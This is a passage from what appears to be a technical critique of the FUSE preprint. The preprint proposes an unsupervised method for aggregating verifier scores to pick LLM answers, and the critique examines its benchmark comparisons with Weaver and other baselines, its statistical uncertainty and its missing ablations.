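| MATH500, 70B | 78.0 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 96.2 | 94.4 |
| MMLU, 70B | 82.6 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 93.1 | 93.7 |
| MMLU Pro, 70B | 69.9 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| IMO Shortlist | 53.3 | 63.8 | 59.7 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |

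FUSE beats the naive ensemble in all ten Llama settings, by 0.4 to 8.7 points and by 4.1 on average. It also beats majority vote in all ten, by 10.0 to 19.4 points. (The preprint's text puts the top of that range at 17.0, but its own figures for GPQA at 70B give 19.4.)

Lee and colleagues also state that FUSE wins 27 of 40 comparisons against supervised baselines. Ten settings and three methods trained on labels make only 30 comparisons, so their count seems to include the best single verifier as a fourth baseline. The published figures give 28 wins, 1 tie and 11 losses with that verifier included, and 19 wins, 1 tie and 10 losses without it. FUSE beats Weaver in five of the ten settings, logistic regression in six and naive Bayes in eight.

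FUSE does this without any labels, which is a good result. But the abstract's claim that it "typically matches or improves upon" such methods is better supported for naive Bayes than for Weaver.

### Mixed questions

Lee and colleagues also combined the first 100 questions from each of the five benchmarks. The supervised methods had labels for 25 of these questions, with five from each benchmark in one version and all 25 from GPQA in the other. The accuracies below are for the remaining 475 questions.

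| Source of labels | Generator | Naive ensemble | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 8B | 63.0% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| All five benchmarks | 70B | 79.4% | 78.3% | 81.8% |
| GPQA only | 8B | 64.2% | 58.4% | 65.2% |
| GPQA only | 70B | 80.8% | 79.6% | 82.4% |

The second version removes 25 hard GPQA questions from the test, so most accuracies rise slightly. But with the 8B model, Weaver's accuracy falls, and FUSE's lead over it grows from 4.3 to 6.8 points. With the 70B model, the lead shrinks from 3.5 to 2.8. Labels from the wrong benchmark therefore reduce Weaver's accuracy only with the 8B model.

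Lee and colleagues attribute FUSE's advantage here to estimating error rates separately for each question. This is plausible, since Weaver pools the questions and does worse than even the naive ensemble on the mixture. However, the test has no results for FUSE in its batched mode, which would have isolated the effect of pooling. We also can't learn much from it about the effect of fitting a classifier, because Weaver and FUSE differ in their pseudo-labels as well as their selection rules.

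### The number of questions behind each difference

Two methods are often both right or both wrong on a question, so only the questions where exactly one is right help show which is better. If there are D such questions and the methods are equally good, the difference between their numbers of correct answers has a standard deviation of √D.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so FUSE's lead of 0.3 points over Weaver at 70B is about half a question (ties make fractions possible). Its lead of 6.8 points over the naive ensemble is about 13 questions. Lee and colleagues do not report confidence intervals or the number of questions that only one of these last two methods answered correctly. If that number were 40, for illustration, the standard deviation of the difference would be 6.3 questions, and FUSE's lead would be about two standard deviations.

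The lead over the naive ensemble is consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the ten Llama settings are not ten independent tests. GPQA Diamond is part of GPQA, both generators answered the same questions, and many of the verifiers are the same.

Each olympiad question accounts for 0.8 points, so FUSE leads Weaver by about two questions, logistic regression by about four and naive Bayes by about six. Its tie with the naive ensemble is unsurprising, because equal weights are hard to beat when the verifiers are this similar. A penalised fit would favour equal weights, but averaging over triplets also limits the influence of any single verifier, and direct argmax on those averages might have done just as well.

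The result on Humanity's Last Exam is the hardest to interpret. FUSE's lead of 2.2 points over Pass@1 is about 14 questions. If FUSE's choice and a random pick differed in correctness on 100 questions, the standard deviation of that lead would be ten questions. FUSE's lead over the best single verifier, GPT-5.2, is only about five questions.

Excluding questions with no correct answer also increases the measured lead. Every selection rule fails on those questions, so including them would lower all the accuracies and shrink the gaps between them. If none of the excluded text questions had a correct answer, FUSE's 14 extra successes over all 2,083 questions would be a lead of 0.7 points. That is an extreme case, because the filter also removed questions with too few successful responses, and the model may have answered some of those questions correctly.

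The exclusion is reasonable for comparing selection rules, but it changes what the accuracies mean. Nearly every remaining question has a correct answer in the pool, so Pass@50 is close to 100%. FUSE therefore recovers less than 5% of the gap between a random pick and perfect selection, compared with 63% on GPQA at 70B.

Errors in the exam's answer key also add uncertainty. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that eight language models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on a corrected version of the exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or reference answer had been faulty. Lee and colleagues used the exam's "rolling" version, which may already include some corrections. Their filter probably removed many of the remaining faulty items, because few sampled answers would match a wrong key. But when some do match, a rule that selects the true answer is marked wrong. A small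 number of such items could change a ranking that depends on 14 questions.

### Direct selection without labels

Several competing methods choose an answer directly from their own estimates of correctness. The next table shows selection accuracy for each Llama model, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Method | 8B average | 70B average | True labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | 49.1% | 69.5% | None |
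| Hidden teachers | 54.0% | 74.3% | None |
| Gaussian mixture | 58.1% | 74.0% | None |
| Naive ensemble | 60.1% | 77.9% | None |
| FUSE | 64.4% | 81.9% | None |
| Weaver | 64.3% | 81.8% | Some |
| Naive Bayes | 59.9% | 79.4% | Some |
| Logistic regression | 60.8% | 82.7% | Some |

The first three methods score below FUSE in every setting. Unlike FUSE, they do not fit a classifier, but they also estimate correctness differently, so their lower scores may come from worse estimates rather than from the lack of a fitted classifier.

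Dawid and Skene's method trails FUSE by 15 points at 8B and 12 at 70B. It assumes that all the verifiers' errors are independent, which is clearly false for these reward models. It also lacks FUSE's search for thresholds that reduce dependence. The preprint does not explain how scores were turned into votes for this method, or whether the method was run on each question separately.

Lack of data is another possible reason. *AGORA* found that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items as *AGORA*'s model to reach the same accuracy, even when both models' assumptions hold. That result concerns judges who rate quality, and the preprint does not compare FUSE with *AGORA*. But it shows that a method can perform worse when there are few items because of how it estimates reliability, regardless of the rule used to choose an answer.

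The method with hidden teachers allows for dependence only between verifiers in the same group. If it finds the wrong groups, its error rates and final estimates are wrong.

The Gaussian mixture uses the original scores and also models dependence. It assumes that the scores of correct answers follow one multivariate normal distribution and those of wrong answers another, then estimates both with the EM algorithm. It reached 41.8% on GPQA Diamond at 8B, compared with 38.4% for the naive ensemble and 42.7% for FUSE, but did worse than the naive ensemble in the other nine settings.

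So keeping the original scores is not enough to make direct selection competitive. But a normal distribution poorly describes the scores of a judge that answers only yes or no, as eight of the 70B model's verifiers do. The mixture is also hard to estimate. With 33 verifiers and unrestricted covariances, it has 1,189 parameters, and a single question provides only 100 answers.

FUSE is most closely related to the rule of Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, from which it takes the formulas for the error rates. It makes four changes to that rule: it fits a classifier, chooses thresholds that reduce dependence, drops verifiers that seem worse than random and averages over triplets. Any improvement over the older rule could therefore come from the last three changes rather than from the classifier. Dropping verifiers may matter a lot on Humanity's Last Exam, where two of the seven verifiers were much weaker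 models than the rest. A naive ensemble of only the verifiers that FUSE keeps would show how much dropping the others matters, but Lee and colleagues do not report one.

### Weaver against FUSE

Weaver is the strongest direct-selection method in these experiments. FUSE's average is only 0.1 points higher than Weaver's for each Llama model. At 70B, they differ by at most 1.2 points on every benchmark. At 8B, FUSE is 9.1 points ahead on MATH500 and 6.6 points behind on GPQA, but the differences across benchmarks almost cancel out in the average.

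Weaver also beats the naive ensemble on all five benchmarks at 70B, by 1.0 to 6.5 points, compared with 0.4 to 6.8 points for FUSE. Direct selection can therefore achieve gains of this size if the pseudo-labels are good enough.

Fitting may still help FUSE, because Weaver uses true labels to estimate the share of correct answers and FUSE does not. If those labels raise Weaver's accuracy, fitting could raise FUSE's by a similar amount and leave the two methods level. Weaver also pools questions, multiplies the probabilities of all the votes, and sets its thresholds differently. FUSE leads by 3.1 points on Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps mainly because Weaver pools questions on subjects from mathematics to literature.

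The Weaver figures are uncertain. Lee and colleagues ran Weaver's public replication code and found several misprints in the original results. The version of Weaver's paper dated August 2026, four months after the *FUSE* preprint, still gives 72.1% for GPQA Diamond at 70B, compared with 64.1% in the rerun. The papers may label the same data differently, since Saad-Falcon and colleagues list a Pass@1 of 42.9% and a Pass@100 of 81.0% for GPQA Diamond, and Lee and colleagues list the same figures for the full GPQA. But Weaver scores only 66.4% on the full GPQA in the rerun, so a different label does not explain the whole gap.

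For MATH500 at 8B, the published accuracy is 80.0%, and the accuracy in the rerun is 74.8%. FUSE leads the rerun by 9.1 points, but its lead over the published figure would be 3.9 points.

The number of labels is also unclear. Lee and colleagues say that Weaver had labels for 5% of questions, while Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 1%. Yet the two papers report identical results for both generators on MMLU and MMLU Pro, so the rerun may have kept the original code's settings.

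The naive ensemble differs between the papers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues average ten reward models chosen by rank on a public leaderboard, which gives 75.4% on MATH500 and 71.4% on MMLU Pro at 70B. Lee and colleagues rescale each verifier's scores within a question and then average all the verifiers, which gives 92.4% and 87.0%. Weaver's published improvement of 17.1 points over unweighted averaging is much larger than its improvement over Lee and colleagues' stronger average.

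### Logistic regression against naive Bayes

The two simplest supervised methods offer another indirect comparison, because naive Bayes resembles the pseudo-labelling step of a direct method and logistic regression resembles FUSE's last step. Logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes on four of five benchmarks at 70B but only two at 8B. It also did better by 1.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 1.1 points on the olympiad problems.

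However, both methods learn from true labels, which FUSE's classifier does not have. The supervised classifiers also learn from one set of questions and select answers to others, while FUSE fits its classifier on the same answers it ranks.

The inputs differ too, since only logistic regression receives the original scores. At 70B, it leads naive Bayes by 3.3 points on average. That is within the range of gains Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured from using original scores instead of votes, so the difference in inputs alone might explain the lead.

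Results from outside question answering show how much the amount of training data can matter. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) tested both Weaver and logistic regression on 26 layout tasks. Weaver had the best F1 on 18 of them. Logistic regression was best on four and worst on nine, but it learned only from a small labelled set, while Weaver also used the verifiers' votes on unlabelled layouts. Here too, the methods differ in more than whether they fit a classifier, and F1 does not measure selection accuracy.

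### The missing comparison

The April 2026 preprint does not compare selection by p̂ with selection by the classifier fitted to p̂ on the same answers, so its accuracies do not show whether fitting the classifier helps, hurts or makes no difference. For example, FUSE's average lead of 4.1 points over the naive ensemble could come from a gain of about 6 points from better estimates and a loss of about 2 points from fitting, or from a gain of about 2 points from each.

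In a few settings, Pass@100 limits how much accuracy fitting the classifier can have lost, because no selection method can exceed it. On MMLU Pro at 70B, FUSE reached 91.4% and Pass@100 is 92.0%, so direct argmax on the same pseudo-labels could have scored at most 0.6 points higher. On MMLU at 70B, the limit is 1.9 points. On GPQA at 8B, FUSE reached 40.5% and Pass@100 is 95.2%, so the limit is too loose to be useful. No similar calculation limits how much the fit may have helped, because direct argmax could have scored far below FUSE.

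The preprint also lacks accuracies that isolate the effect of the thresholds or of triplet averaging, so we can't calculate the effect of fitting by subtracting the effects of the other steps.

Lee and colleagues also relied on earlier tests when they chose to drop weak verifiers, average over triplets and leave out cross-fitting by default in FUSE. Measuring selection accuracy requires true labels, even though FUSE uses none when it runs. The preprint doesn't say which data they used to make these choices. If they used the benchmarks in the table, the reported accuracies may be slightly optimistic.

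The verifiers in the two new test beds scored each answer once, with randomness turned off. Lee and colleagues left out a baseline that averages repeated scores from a single verifier, arguing that averaging does not change that verifier's balanced accuracy. They acknowledge that balanced accuracy does not determine selection accuracy, and we have seen judges whose averaged scores separate tied answers. A comparison at equal cost between one strong verifier called seven times and seven verifiers called once each would therefore have been informative, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, where the best verifier came within a point of FUSE.

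FUSE appeared at ICML 2026, and the conference's listing has the same abstract as the preprint. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no later version, public review or follow-up study that compares the two selection rules, and no public code for FUSE itself. The raw data for all three test beds are public, so other researchers could compare the rules without generating or scoring new answers, though they would have to choose the surrogate loss and penalty themselves.
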